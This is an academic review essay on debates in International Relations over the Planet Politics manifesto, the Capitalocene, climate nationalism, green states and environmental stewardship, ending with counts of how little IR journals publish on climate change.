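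Moore describes the Capitalocene as a method for finding turning points in the history of capitalism, not as a rival geological epoch or a claim that economic motives explain everything. He also wants to replace "anthropogenic climate change" with "capitalogenic climate change". He and Malm disagree sharply about how to apply the concept. Moore thinks Malm fetishizes coal and tells too European a story, while Malm, according to Moore, considers him a follower of Bruno Latour.

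"Latourian" is an insult among these critics, which is awkward for Chandler and colleagues, who rely on Latour. They say the Capitalocene heralds a change in how we understand what exists, because it ends the division between culture and nature and with it the confidence that governments can steer events. Moore attacks this sort of writing in his article. He complains that critical theorists have abandoned the history of classes and empires for philosophical propositions, and merely set their own phrases against other people's. Chandler and colleagues take the word "Capitalocene" from Moore but leave out most of his argument. They give no history of capitalism, and they often write "Anthropocene/Capitalocene" as if the two words were interchangeable.

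They also concede that capitalism is not the only system that destroys the environment, as the communist governments of Russia and China showed. This damages their argument. Soviet planners, who did not answer to private shareholders, drained most of the Aral Sea to grow cotton. Some historians of the world economy, such as Immanuel Wallerstein, have answered that the Soviet Union was part of a capitalist system because it competed and traded within one. But if every industrial society counts as capitalist, comparing them cannot show that capitalism causes the destruction.

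According to a reviewer whose comments appeared alongside his *Author's Response*, Dipesh Chakrabarty objects instead that the question behind the Capitalocene, how to distribute responsibility, moves too quickly to a human frame and fails to address the planet itself. Even a correct division of blame would not explain how an ice sheet will behave. Liu (2026), in *Climate Katechon Politics*, finds that the stories of the Anthropocene and the Capitalocene share a structure, because both trace the crisis to an improper relationship between some class of human subjects and natural objects. On that reading, Chandler and colleagues blame a different group of people but explain the crisis in the same way.

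Levine and colleagues begin their reply with this question of names, and defend bringing human politics into geological time. There is no need to pick one word, because "Anthropocene" is useful for describing what has happened to the Earth, while Malm's and Moore's histories better explain who did it and why. Burke and Fishel have since moved closer to their critics' views by tying the modern state to capitalism and colonial extraction. *Planetary Politics* (2025), the programme for a British International Studies Association roundtable on their latest book, includes the question of whether the state is doomed to remain entangled with capitalism.

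### What the planet tells us

Burke and colleagues wrote in the manifesto that "the planet is telling us that there are limits to human freedom" and that there are "political choices we can no longer have". They also declared that it was no longer legitimate to understand politics as a clash between human preferences and interests. Chandler and colleagues reply that the planet is indifferent to human projects and tells us nothing, and that people who claim to pass on its messages are giving their own views an authority that no one can question. They call this the "God trick", the theorist Donna Haraway's phrase for pretending to see everything from nowhere in particular. They conclude that the manifesto amounts to a call to abolish politics.

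In one of their two replies, Levine and colleagues say their essay rested on a far-reaching idea of reflexivity, meaning that scholars should keep questioning the position from which they see the world. The last part of the manifesto supports this. There, Burke and colleagues deny that they describe the world from a great height, and they expect realists, feminists, liberals and others to go on contesting one another's claims. Elsewhere they write that saving life on the planet will involve conflict and "ongoing contestation", which is hard to reconcile with wanting to abolish politics.

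But these passages are mostly about knowledge, so they do little to answer Chandler and colleagues, who are mostly worried about power. Being modest about one's theories does not protect anyone from a badly designed institution. Although the manifesto discusses the limits of concepts at length, it includes almost nothing about how an Earth System Council might abuse its position.

The other reply is that the Earth and its changes really do communicate, an argument that Levine and colleagues support with what they call multiple "cosmo-visions". Many societies have treated the behaviour of rivers, animals and weather as something that addresses people and calls for a response. This view is respectable, but someone still has to interpret the message, and the critics were asking who that would be. A diver can learn from a bleached coral reef that the water has been too hot, but not whether her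 government should close the nearby port, restrict fishing or ban short flights. Two people who both listen carefully to the reef may disagree about all three.

Chandler and colleagues accuse Burke and Fishel of wanting rule by enlightened overlords. Burke and Fishel's plan for elected assemblies partly answers this charge. Chandler and colleagues quote the 2016 version, in which each ecological region would have a democratic assembly and a constitution "focused solely on the preservation and repair of its ecology". They treat this as more top-down regulation, without addressing the word "democratic". The real problem is the word "solely". Many constitutions protect a few rights from majorities but leave most decisions open. Under this constitution, an assembly for the Amazon could debate how to protect the forest, but not whether to give up a small part of it for a road to a hospital. That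 is a serious restriction, but it falls far short of rule by enlightened overlords.

In *The Plural Planet*, Ari-Elmeri Hyvönen seeks a democratic alternative to both positions. He starts from Hannah Arendt's idea that plurality is the law of the earth, meaning that the world is always inhabited by many different people and never by "Man". Hyvönen reads this law through the Roman *lex*, which emerged from the struggle between the plebeians and the patricians. Such a law creates a relationship between people who remain opposed, and does not depend on anyone being able to speak for the planet. This goes further than either the manifesto or the critique. Burke and colleagues want limits and Chandler and colleagues want conflict, but neither group explains how conflict might produce limits that people accept.

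### Dog walkers, dolphins and honeyguides

Chandler and colleagues call their alternative a "Non-Manifesto for the Capitalocene". They begin by refusing to treat the international arena as the source of politics or to support emergency measures by any authority. They say this is not a call for inaction. They want "bottom-up" change that challenges the foundations of society, and borrow a three-part plan from the geographer Simon Springer: express rage at neoliberalism, reject it, and start to live in ways that prefigure a better world. They also mention "de-development" and economic democracy as priorities, but define neither.

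Chandler and colleagues offer small-scale examples as evidence that people can live with other species without exploiting them. Cudworth has studied people who walk their dogs together in Britain, and considers these groups "posthuman communities" because they include bonds between species. In southern Brazil, dolphins drive mullet towards fishers who stand in the shallows with nets, and both catch more. In parts of Africa, a bird called the honeyguide leads people to wild bees' nests, where the people take the honey and the bird eats the wax.

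The Brazilian fishers' friendship with dolphins shows that people and other species can cooperate, although the mullet they catch do not benefit. But the article does not explain how anyone would close a coal-fired power station. It names no organisation that would bring about the "concerted assault" on power that Chandler and colleagues demand, and it does not say what should happen first. Nor does it deal with the obvious case in which one community gives up coal and the next one burns it. Even the fishers depend on more than the dolphins. Industrial boats catch mullet offshore before the fish reach the coast, and the federal government in Brasília sets the quota.

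Chandler and colleagues' argument has an internal tension. If a worldwide economic system is causing the ecological crisis, local experiments seem unlikely to solve it, yet they have ruled out most of the institutions that operate on the same scale as that system. They reply that the Anthropocene is full of feedbacks and surprises, so the idea of controlling it through policy from above is a fantasy. But doctors treat bodies, which are also full of feedbacks, with some success. If complexity made deliberate action hopeless, it would undermine the case for revolutions as well as treaties.

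Levine and colleagues' strongest argument is that the manifesto always called for both resistance and governance. The text supports this. Burke and colleagues wrote that planet politics must be "a practice of governance and of subversion" at many scales, and that the resistance was already under way while the governance was "struggling to be born". They wanted to work with activist networks as well as draft treaties. Chandler and colleagues criticise the manifesto's plans for governance but share its support for resistance, which they describe more vaguely than the manifesto does.

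### Whose world is ending

Audra Mitchell, who co-wrote the manifesto, later published a criticism with Aadita Chaudhury that applies to much of the writing around it. Their article in *International Relations* (Mitchell and Chaudhury 2020) examines the growing number of books and essays that predict the end of the world. The writers of these works claim to speak for all humanity, but Mitchell and Chaudhury argue that they are more concerned with protecting the future of whiteness, because they dread losing a way of life that white people in rich countries enjoy. Many Black and Indigenous peoples have already lived through the destruction of their worlds by conquest and slavery, and writers who place the apocalypse in the future have either forgotten them or never counted their worlds. Mitchell and Chaudhury recommend the fiction and thought of Black and Indigenous writers and other people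 of colour, who imagine futures after such catastrophes in which their own communities flourish.

The manifesto that Mitchell helped to write is open to this criticism. It closes with a vision of drowned cities, failed crops, strange new wars and "vast streams of human homeless", a phrase that presents refugees as part of the scenery of disaster. It relies on Roy Scranton, an American writer who served in Iraq and who declares in *Learning to Die in the Anthropocene* that our civilisation is already finished. Chandler and colleagues also quote Scranton with approval, so both sides of the 2018 debate share this fault. In the manifesto's favour, its "sacrifice zones" are places where disaster has already happened, and Burke and colleagues ask readers to learn from Indigenous and marginalised ways of understanding the world.

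Delf Rothe, a political scientist in Hamburg, approached the same writing through theology. Eschatology is the part of religious doctrine that deals with the last things: the end of the world, judgement and what follows. Rothe (2020) argued that climate politics has a secular version of it. According to IFSH's *Apocalyptic thinking in global climate politics*, a summary by the Hamburg peace research institute, Rothe distinguishes three ways of talking about the end:

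- **Eco-catastrophism** puts the catastrophe in the near future and wants the UN to manage a planetary emergency.
- **Eco-modernism** sees a long, gradual process that people can steer with new technology.
- **Planetary realism** holds that the catastrophe has already arrived, and calls for a hard-headed politics of adaptation and resilience.

Each view of time leads to its own programme. Rothe's article mentions planet politics in its title, and the manifesto has traces of two of these views. Its Council with a task of "action and warning" belongs to eco-catastrophism, while its talk of the "planetary real" and of adapting to a world already made sounds like planetary realism. It is possible to hold both views, since some future sea-level rise is now unavoidable and much of the rest still depends on future emissions. But a single catastrophe, whether past or future, describes the problem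 poorly, because the damage mostly grows with each further tenth of a degree. Talk of a single end makes it harder to see why stopping at 2.4 degrees is much better than stopping at 2.7.

Rothe makes a sharper criticism of planetary realists who look to Indigenous peoples for guidance. In *After the end of the world?*, Chipato and Chandler (2023) quote his complaint that these writers value Indigenous knowledge only where white people can appropriate it to secure their own survival. They also cite the Indigenous anthropologist Zoe Todd, who observes that the entanglement of nature and culture, which Western theorists present as a discovery, has been part of Indigenous thought for generations. The manifesto is open to Rothe's criticism because it treats other people's traditions as a stock of useful ideas. Burke and colleagues write that people must "draw on every possible resource" against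 mass extinction, and explain that this means mobilising many worldviews, including Indigenous ones. Burke and Fishel's later plan shows much more respect by giving Indigenous landowners votes in an ecoregion assembly, which they could use to refuse what others propose.

Apocalyptic language also has defenders. *Apocalypse from Below* observes that mid-twentieth-century liberals associated it with Nazi and Soviet totalitarianism, and that green thinkers, including Rothe, Mitchell and Chaudhury, now link it to authoritarian and discriminatory responses to climate change. It adds that other theorists have recently tried to reclaim the idea. They have a case, because the objection to "the end of the world" as a slogan depends a good deal on who uses it. A resident of a low-lying atoll, for example, is not protecting anyone's privilege when she says that her world is ending.

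### The receding horizon

Lundborg doubts that scholars can carry out the change of outlook that the manifesto and Mitchell's work on extinction both demand. In work published in 2023, Lundborg argues that people who want IR to stop putting humans at the centre are setting up a future ideal and asking others to work towards it. To do this, they have to declare one age over and describe another that should replace it, which only a human being can do, as the author of history. Each attempt to move beyond the human therefore confirms the human in the leading role, and the goal stays out of reach.

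Lundborg illustrates this with an oddity in the manifesto. Burke and colleagues say that humans and nature already form one "social nature", yet they also ask readers to bring about a politics that accepts it. It seems strange to strive for a reality that has already arrived. This particular puzzle is easy to resolve, because a fact can be true long before institutions recognise it, just as smoking caused cancer for centuries before governments acknowledged the link.

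Lundborg's main argument confuses seeing the world from a human point of view with valuing only human beings. People cannot avoid the first, but they can still value other species. Some of the governments that voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, for example, acted partly for the sake of the whales. Lundborg shows that IR will always have a human point of view, but Mitchell and Burke mainly want it to be less human-centred in what it values. An ideal such as honesty can also be worth having even if nobody fully reaches it.

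Lundborg turns from ideals to the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who distinguished the future that we plan or predict from *l'avenir*, the arrival of something nobody expected. Lundborg argues that IR should study how the life of the international system depends on encounters with this unexpected future, which may be an opportunity as well as a threat. The idea is a useful warning to people who write manifestos, who tend to be sure what the future should look like. But it leaves out a lot as a response to climate change, because scientists already expect much of the danger. A government that waited for the unforeseeable would neglect floods that its own engineers had forecast.

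### The Black Horizon

Farai Chipato and David Chandler go further and reject the search for better futures. They divide their opponents into two groups. "Critical" writers, among them Latour, Haraway and those behind the manifesto, hope to govern differently by recognising how entangled humans are with everything else. "Affirmative" writers look for new worlds in the lives of people whom modernity has oppressed. Chipato and Chandler think both groups try to salvage something from a world built on antiblackness, the treatment of Black people as less than fully human, and so leave its foundations in place. They call their own position the "Black Horizon" and argue that criticism should negate that world rather than imagine a productive replacement.

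This is hard to reconcile with what Chandler wrote in 2018. Chandler, Cudworth and Hobden then described the manifesto as a revival of 1990s liberalism and treated Haraway's "making kin" with other species as part of the remedy. In 2023 Chipato and Chandler grouped the manifesto with Haraway and criticised writers who greet the Anthropocene as an opportunity, which is how the 2018 article had described it. The later article is a stronger objection to the dog walkers and dolphins than anything in "Defending Planet Politics", and its new classification seems to weaken the earlier charge of recycled liberalism.

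The coast of Guyana is a hard case for the Black Horizon because the sea defences that protect most Guyanese belong to the world that slavery built. The coast lies below high tide, and enslaved Africans dug the first canals and dams that made it habitable, moving millions of tons of clay with shovels. Today's defences developed from those works, and many of the people living behind them are descendants of the enslaved diggers. As the sea rises, people will have to build the defences higher.

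## The case for keeping the state at the centre

Several scholars argue that planetary threats make states more necessary, while recognising that states can also profit from activities that worsen those threats. Guyana's government, for example, maintains the country's sea walls, and nobody else there could organise the defence of the whole coast. But since 2022 it has funded a growing share of its budget with money from offshore oil, and few governments have a stronger reason to want more drilling.

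Their arguments mix two claims. The first is that states are indispensable, meaning that nothing adequate will happen without them. The second is that they are sufficient, meaning that states organised much as they are now will do enough. Hardly anyone defends the second claim. Proponents of planet politics do not deny the first, since Burke and Fishel need governments to adopt a coal treaty, and Blake and Gilman leave economic policy to national governments. To disagree with them, a defender of the state has to show something more, such as that states must keep the final say, or that people will make sacrifices only for a nation.

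### Sacrifice for the nation

Anatol Lieven, a scholar and former journalist, makes the case for nationalism in *Climate Change and the Nation State* (2020). In *Painting Nationalism Green*, Lola Seaton contrasts him with a space tourism enthusiast who hopes that people who see the Earth from orbit will think less of "all these different little countries".

Lieven argues that an international agreement cuts no emissions until governments carry it out. As Georgetown University in Qatar (2021) put it when announcing one of his lectures, "only states can take the measures and mobilise the resources required". In *National Responsibility*, an essay in The Point from the first year of the pandemic, he adds that a government has to defeat entrenched financial and political interests and then keep its policy going for decades, which requires a consensus that includes conservative voters. Drawing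 on David Hume, he argues that most people feel committed to those closest to them and care less about people more distant from them. He concludes that a politician who needs real sacrifice should appeal to the nation rather than to humanity.

Georgetown University in Qatar's summary of the book calls nationalism the most powerful force for making people care about later generations. People not yet born cannot vote or retaliate, but a patriot may still feel an obligation to them as future members of the nation.

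Lieven takes most of his evidence from the twentieth century. The New Deal and the European welfare states lasted because conservatives as well as socialists came to accept them. Mark Malloch-Brown, reviewing the book, notes that Lieven approvingly quotes wartime slogans that told civilians to walk short distances and take five-inch baths. The pandemic is a newer example, since only governments could enforce lockdowns and close borders. Lieven uses Pakistan to show what happens without national feeling. Every attempt at development has failed there, he says, because people put family, clan and sect first. He contrasts it with the Baltic states, where nationalist leaders forbade ethnic violence around 1990 to avoid giving Moscow a pretext.

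These cases show that a cohesive nation can do difficult things, but they give little evidence of which ones it will choose. Lieven praises Estonia for the honesty of its reforms after independence. For more than two decades, Estonia also kept making most of its electricity from oil shale, a very dirty fuel, partly because it did not want to depend on Russia. Qatar, where Lieven was living when he wrote the essay, was using its schools and media to encourage national feeling, and its emissions per person are among the highest in the world.

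Lieven's argument is also missing a step. He reasons that unchecked climate change will mortally threaten Western nations, and that an ethic of national responsibility therefore requires them to cut their own emissions. Suppose a country produces 1 per cent of the world's emissions and would suffer 1 per cent of the damage. Cutting a tonne costs it $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, but only $2 of damage to the country itself. If it acts alone and considers only its own interest, it should not make the cut. If every other country cuts in proportion, so that global emissions fall by 100 tonnes for each tonne it cuts, it still pays $50 but now avoids $200 of damage to itself. The national interest therefore supports a deal in which others cut too, which means returning to the bargaining that Burke and colleagues complain about. A nationalist may also ask, as Waltz's insecure states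 do, whether a rival will gain more from the deal. Lockdowns were easier to justify because they protected the people who put up with them, and did so within weeks.

Lieven concedes that international agreements are "highly valuable", that poorer countries will be the worst victims for some time, and that rich countries therefore have a duty to humanity to cut emissions. He wants a civic nationalism open to immigrants, and warns that an ethnic version in today's mixed societies would tend towards fascism. But he gives no assurance that politicians who set out to build civic nationalism will not end up with the ethnic kind, and his own account of Georgia in the 1990s, where ethnic nationalism tore the country apart, is a reason to worry. Politicians may not have an entirely free choice about nationalism, since *Climate nationalism* (2024), a paper from the Bennett School in Cambridge, predicts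 that climate change will push citizens towards the nation-state in any case.

### Fishel's question

Stefanie Fishel was one of several scholars who discussed the book in the journal *New Perspectives*. Her *Can climate nationalism save us?* (2021) identifies the idea on which the rest of the argument depends: a nation, as an "imagined community" whose members will mostly never meet, creates a political space with enough territory and enough sense of time to demand sacrifices. *Response from Anatol Lieven* (2021) describes climate change as by far the greatest threat to humanity and nationalism as "a potentially useful tool", but by no means the only one. This is a weaker claim than saying that only nations can address climate change.

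Fishel, by contrast, described her long-term project in the H-Diplo roundtable by Sluga and colleagues as a critique of the nation-state as the container for politics. She asked for an international politics with a "relational ethos rather than a survivalist one", and wants people to experience themselves as one species among more than eight million. This matters in practice because a nation that acts only to survive may decide that a sea wall and a guarded border are cheaper than closing its coal mines.

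But few people so far have been willing to pay a tax out of relational feeling. Planetary loyalty is possible, since national loyalty also had to be invented. Lieven estimates that it took about seven hundred years to turn the subjects of the Capetian kings into the French nation. Even if a planetary community formed in a tenth of that time, it would not exist until near the end of this century.

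Some advocates of planetary politics have begun to look for a compromise. In *Green Nationalism*, Nathan Gardels reports Nils Gilman's call in Venice for an order that goes beyond the nation-state. Gardels then suggests that the present political mood, though poorly suited to planetary problems, may still offer a way forward. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, where Gilman works.

Burke and Fishel raise a more serious objection in *The Ecology Politic*. They argue that governments fail because they try to solve the crisis through the institutions that produced it, above all a state that still depends on extraction. Guyana is a good example, since each new oil well helps to pay for defences that its oil will make more necessary. O'Lear, Masse and colleagues (2022) reach a similar view in *Disaster Making in the Capitalocene* by studying floods, fires and epidemics. They observe that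 the UN, in its framework for reducing disaster risk, asks governments to prepare better but hardly addresses the burning of fossil fuels. They criticise planet politics for the same reason, counting it among the approaches that leave out the question of who caused the damage.

If Lieven's states cannot afford to stop extracting, stronger states will only extract more efficiently. But states vary greatly in how much they depend on revenue from extraction. Denmark was the European Union's largest oil producer when its parliament decided in 2020 to offer no more licensing rounds and to end production by 2050. It could do so because oil revenue had become a small part of its budget. The same decision would cost Guyana far more. Burke and Fishel have therefore identified a real obstacle, but it depends on how a state raises its money, not on its being a state.

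### A wider national interest

Jonathan Symons, of Macquarie University, relies less on patriotism than Lieven does. In *Realist climate ethics* (2018) he draws on classical realism, the school of Hans Morgenthau, which is older than Waltz's theory and more concerned with how leaders ought to make decisions. Classical realists advise leaders to put the security of the state above private moral concerns and to look for the lesser evil among policies that could work. They assume that most states will comply poorly with the demands of justice.

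In the 1950s the hydrogen bomb meant that states pursuing their security in the usual way might kill everyone. Morgenthau concluded that they had to act together to protect an enlarged, collective national interest. Symons applies the same reasoning to the climate. If the ordinary pursuit of security risks making much of the planet uninhabitable, a prudent leader has to count preserving the whole system as part of the national interest. Symons accepts the manifesto's point that politics as usual endangers the Earth, but leaves states in charge of the remedy. Symons wants them to direct low-carbon innovation, adapt to climate change, and make agreements that put ambition ahead of distributional justice.

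The nuclear analogy is only partly encouraging, since the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads after Morgenthau wrote, and a climate deal needs many more parties. The emphasis on innovation has better support. German subsidies and Chinese factories, which both served national industrial aims, helped to cut the price of solar panels by about 90% during the 2010s. A country that would not spend $50 to avoid a tonne of emissions will still avoid it if a solar farm is cheaper than a coal plant, and its citizens do not have to consume less. Putting fairness second is riskier, even on realist grounds, because India can refuse a deal it considers unfair and is large enough for its refusal to matter.

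Stewart Patrick has proposed a similar "ecological realism", in which governments would treat preserving the biosphere as a core national interest and a central aim of national security policy. The Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank that published his proposal, has since issued a statement of "Climate Realism" that takes an opposing view. According to Colgan and Genovese (2025), in *Global Climate Politics after the Return of President Trump*, its supporters expect the world to miss the Paris targets and prefer new technology and adaptation to near-term cuts. The supporters also want the United States to lead on geoengineering, and contemplate coercing countries whose emissions are rising fast. The Council's statement rejects as a fallacy the idea that cutting American emissions can make a meaningful difference to the climate.

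Colgan and Genovese call this programme a Faustian bargain. It accepts more warming now in the hope of a broader political coalition later, but has no plan for winning over parties that regard climate science as a hoax. It also assumes that rich countries can insulate themselves from wars and displacement elsewhere. They rightly add that the programme is only loosely related to realism in IR, but it is still a problem for Lieven and Symons. Both hoped that appeals to national interest would persuade governments that moral appeals had not, but people who want to cut emissions more slowly now appeal to national interest too.

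A nation seldom has a single interest in climate policy. Colgan and Genovese divide the parties by what they own. Farmers and people with coastal homes have reason to want lower emissions, while oil well owners and workers have reason to resist. What a government calls the national interest depends partly on which of these groups is winning. *Realist climate action*, an article on political theory, starts from the case in which citizens refuse the policies that their country's long-term stability requires. A leader then cannot both follow voters' wishes and protect the country's future. Lieven's nationalism is best understood as an attempt to resolve this conflict by persuading voters to support such policies.

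### Remaking the state

Robyn Eckersley, a political theorist at the University of Melbourne, wanted to change who counts when a government decides. Her book *The Green State* (2004) begins with three reasons why environmentalists distrust states:

- rivalry under anarchy pushes them to exploit nature
- they need economic growth to raise taxes and keep public support
- liberal democracy ignores anyone who has no vote

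Eckersley accepts all three as descriptions of existing states, conceding more to the later manifesto than Lieven or Symons does. But she denies that they are permanent. Environmental treaties had multiplied, some industries had grown while polluting less, and citizens had won new rights to information and consultation.

She proposes a democratic mechanism. Everyone a decision puts at risk, including foreigners, future generations and other species, should have some chance to take part in it or be represented. A state could move towards this by writing the precautionary principle into its constitution, giving citizens the right to sue on nature's behalf, and setting up an independent environmental defender. Neighbouring countries could give each other's citizens a voice in decisions with effects across the border. The state would keep its sovereignty but use it as a trustee for people and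 ecosystems inside and outside its territory.

No state has done all of this, though some have tried parts of it. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 law. The commissioner opposed a new motorway across the Gwent Levels wetlands, and in 2019 the first minister cancelled it, citing its cost and environmental damage. The commissioner can advise ministers but cannot overrule them. States can also reverse such reforms. Hungary had an independent parliamentary commissioner for future generations from 2008, but its government reduced the post to a deputy ombudsman's job a few years later.

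Colgan and Genovese cite research suggesting that robust democratic institutions support environmental ambition, but their review of 2025 also includes two cases that fit this pattern poorly. Mark Carney's government in Canada dropped the consumer carbon tax shortly before winning an election, and Australia's Labor government approved a long extension of a huge gas project shortly after winning one. Both countries have elections, free media and environmental lawyers. A green state would also need voters who wanted one, and Eckersley's reforms would do more to help existing supporters than to win new ones.

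Eckersley, like Burke and Fishel, would give nature representatives and make protecting it a purpose of government. They disagree about whether such a polity can develop inside existing states. Burke and Fishel say that a radically different model is needed. But governments would have to ratify their assemblies, and a government that had already become something like Eckersley's green state would be much more likely to do so.

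### A new rule among states

Bull thought that environmentalism, if it succeeded, would make the system of states obsolete. Robert Falkner argues in *Environmentalism and Global International Society* (2021) that the society of states absorbed environmentalism instead. Falkner works in the English School, which Bull helped to found. It distinguishes primary institutions, which are deep-rooted practices such as diplomacy, from secondary ones, which are particular treaties and organisations. Most scholars of environmental politics study the treaties, but Falkner claims that a new primary institution, environmental stewardship, underlies these treaties.

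Conservation societies and scientists began lobbying governments to protect the environment in the early 1900s. They failed repeatedly until the mass environmental movement of the 1960s gave some powerful states a reason to take up the cause. At Stockholm in 1972, governments declared "the protection and improvement of the human environment" to be the duty of all governments. Developing countries contested what this meant, but by the Rio summit of 1992 every part of the world had accepted the norm in some form. Hundreds of treaties followed from it. Falkner finds the norm's spread rapid by the standards of international society, where human rights, for example, have struggled to gain the same standing. He also finds it surprising, because states did not need environmental stewardship to keep order among themselves.

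In an earlier article, *The emergence of environmental stewardship as a primary institution of global international society* (2017), Falkner and Buzan conclude that the norm is likely to last. The second Trump administration is a severe test of that prediction. Colgan and Genovese count more than 140 environmental rules that it rolled back in its first 100 days. States often break norms, and a norm can survive this as long as they make excuses, because in doing so they admit that it applies. Trump made no excuse and told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that climate change was a "con job". The norm will be at risk if other large states start to talk the same way, but it will survive if they keep promising cuts and missing their targets, though its survival may make no difference to the climate.

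Falkner acknowledges the main limit of the argument, which is that environmental stewardship has had little or no effect on war, the balance of power, great power management or nationalism. The lack of effect on nationalism is a problem for Lieven, whose plan depends on making nationalism green. Falkner also says that international society has repeatedly fallen short, and he leaves open whether states can respond effectively and in time. He still defends them, arguing that any response will need their cooperation and that no alternative to the present system is currently available.

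Simon Dalby cites Falkner's book in the H-Diplo roundtable and draws a gloomier lesson from the same history. He grants some "notable narrow successes", above all on ozone, but thinks governments have never made the situation a priority despite its seriousness. He says the Paris conference handed a planetary problem to sovereign states, and this "has not worked very well, at least so far". Falkner would probably not disagree, and the two differ mainly over how much a shared duty is worth when states have accepted it but not yet carried it out.

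### One planet, many societies

Olaf Corry's argument would hold even if stewardship had changed nothing. In *Nature and the international* (2020), he agrees with the manifesto that IR has a weak grasp of nature and treats it as an external environment for states to manage. But he thinks environmentalists make the opposite mistake, because they see one planet and so overlook that its people are divided into many societies.

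Corry builds on Justin Rosenberg, a British theorist who argues that the proper subject of IR is what follows from this plurality. Societies compete with one another, copy one another and develop at different speeds, which changes how they use the natural world. Japan is an example. After American steam warships entered Edo Bay in 1853, Japan's rulers feared the fate of other Asian countries, and within fifty years the country had railways, large coal mines and a modern steelworks. Studying Japanese society alone, or humanity as a whole, could not explain why Japan developed those mines.

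Corry (2020), in *Concluding Discussion*, also explains the discipline's blindness differently. Burke and colleagues suspected that the threat of nuclear war had driven moral argument out of IR. Corry points instead to the decline of geopolitics around the Second World War, when scholars were dividing knowledge into natural and social sciences. He warns that attempts to bring nature back tend to adopt a global framing that hides the international. The impatience Burke and colleagues show in their manifesto with India's request for "equitable carbon space" is an example, because from India's perspective the request is part of a dispute with countries that industrialised first.

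Dalby, who co-wrote the manifesto, has come close to accepting this. In the roundtable he praised Blake and Gilman for not assuming that sovereignty claims would disappear once international relations gave way to "a politics of the world". He also compared Rotterdam with Jakarta. Both cities face flooding from the sea, but Rotterdam has engineering options that Jakarta cannot yet afford.

Corry defends the international rather than the state. His argument shows that a planetary politics has to deal with the existence of many societies, and that abolishing states would not change this. Each of the 15 assemblies in Burke and Fishel's plan would have its own rivers, coasts and livelihoods to protect, and an ambassador from the Amazon would have as much reason to bargain hard as Brazil's does now. The argument does not show that states are the best way to organise societies, or that they will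 solve anything.

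## How far the discipline has taken up the planet

Corry and Burke and colleagues agree that IR has a weak grasp of nature, a view they reached mainly by reading its theorists. Other scholars have tried to measure the neglect. Katzenstein (2025), in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three figures:

- Among some 6,000 presentations at the 2015 meeting of the International Studies Association, one title mentioned the Anthropocene.
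- A search for the word in four leading journals in 2018 found nothing.
- Fewer than 3 per cent of about 4,000 scholars surveyed listed climate change as their main area of research, although IR scholars largely agree that it is the most important issue facing the world.

The figures do suggest neglect, but all three need correcting or qualifying.

### Where the figures come from

Harrington got the conference figure by counting abstracts rather than titles, which makes the finding a little stronger because an abstract has far more room for the word. Harrington does not explain how the search worked. The meeting took place more than a year before the manifesto appeared, so the figure doesn't measure how the discipline responded to it. But the word was already common elsewhere. By February 2016, Harrington found 1,640 articles on Google Scholar with "Anthropocene" in the title.

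For the book, Katzenstein and a research assistant searched *International Organization*, *International Studies Quarterly*, the *Review of International Political Economy* and *World Politics* by keyword. In a footnote, Katzenstein warns that keyword searches are not totally accurate and mentions two articles by Bentley Allan that address the Anthropocene, both published in 2017 in two of the four journals. Either the search missed them or it covered only part of each article, and Katzenstein does not say which. The search also left out *Millennium*, which had published both Harrington's article and the manifesto.

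Katzenstein also took the survey figure from Harrington. It comes from the Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary. According to TRIP's *Faculty Surveys*, the 2014 survey identified 12,602 IR scholars in 32 countries, and 5,139 of them responded. Harrington's figure is 2.44 per cent of 3,977 scholars, or about 97 people, who named the global environment as their main area. That category is broader than climate change, so the 97 would include any who work mainly on whaling, forests or the ozone layer, but an expert on drought and civil war might well have chosen "security" instead.

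The share was slightly higher among American scholars. In its next survey, TRIP (2017) found that 49 of them, or 3.2 per cent, worked mainly on global environmental politics, compared with 356 on security. Fewer worked mainly on international law (40) or global health (10). These shares may have changed since then. TRIP surveyed American scholars again in 2022 and has issued a partial report.

Katzenstein overstates how far scholars agree about the importance of climate change. Green and Hale (2017), in *Reversing the Marginalization of Global Environmental Politics in International Relations*, cite a TRIP poll from February 2016 in which 51 per cent of American IR scholars put climate change among the three most important policy issues facing the United States, and 52 per cent chose conflict in the Middle East. Arnett (2019), in *Are Scholars Neglecting Climate Change as a Foreign Policy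 Threat?*, reports that a majority chose climate change again in a late 2017 poll, but also gives the count as 385 of 1,565 scholars, about a quarter. Both can be true only if many of the 1,565 did not answer that question. By either figure, far more scholars consider climate change important than study it.

### Counting articles

Several researchers have counted what IR scholars publish. Green and Hale used a TRIP database of 5,306 articles from 12 leading journals. TRIP's coders recorded each article's subfield and main topic, asking whether a scholar interested in that topic would want to find the article again. In *Climate Change and International Relations* (2020), Sending, Øverland and Hornburg surveyed five major journals. George Moody, writing for E-IR in 2024, searched the 25 highest-impact IR journals for "climate change", "global warming", "climate crisis" and "Anthropocene", then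 checked the titles and abstracts of the results by hand.

| Count | Journals | Years | What it measured | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Hale | 12 | 1980–2012 | Environment as the subfield | 1.23% |
| Green and Hale | 12 | 1980–2012 | Environment as a main topic | 2.34% |
| Sending and colleagues | 5 | 2015–2019 | Climate change | 0.77% |
| Moody | 25 | 2017–2021 | Any of four climate terms | 6% |

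The last row does not show that attention rose. Moody's list includes *Global Environmental Politics*, where 43.4 per cent of articles matched, and *Marine Policy*, where 12 per cent did. *Marine Policy* also publishes many more articles a year than a typical IR journal, so it probably raises the average. *World Politics* had no matches, and its most recent article on climate change was from 2015.

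Attention had been growing before that, from a very low level. Almost a quarter of the environmental articles in Green and Hale's data appeared between 2010 and 2012, and 60 per cent of those were about climate change. Most of the other planetary boundaries have had much less attention. Only two of the 5,306 articles were about fisheries, although by Green and Hale's account fish provide about a fifth of the protein people eat, and states argue over them constantly.

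IR's main journals also neglect subjects other than the environment. Migration accounted for 1.34 per cent of the articles and human rights for 2.68 per cent. Green and Hale answer that scholars do not rate those subjects as highly when asked what matters most in world politics, so the gap between importance and attention is unique to the environment. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish what share of articles the environment should have, since a scholar who thinks climate change is the world's biggest problem can still have good reasons to study something else, such as Sudan.

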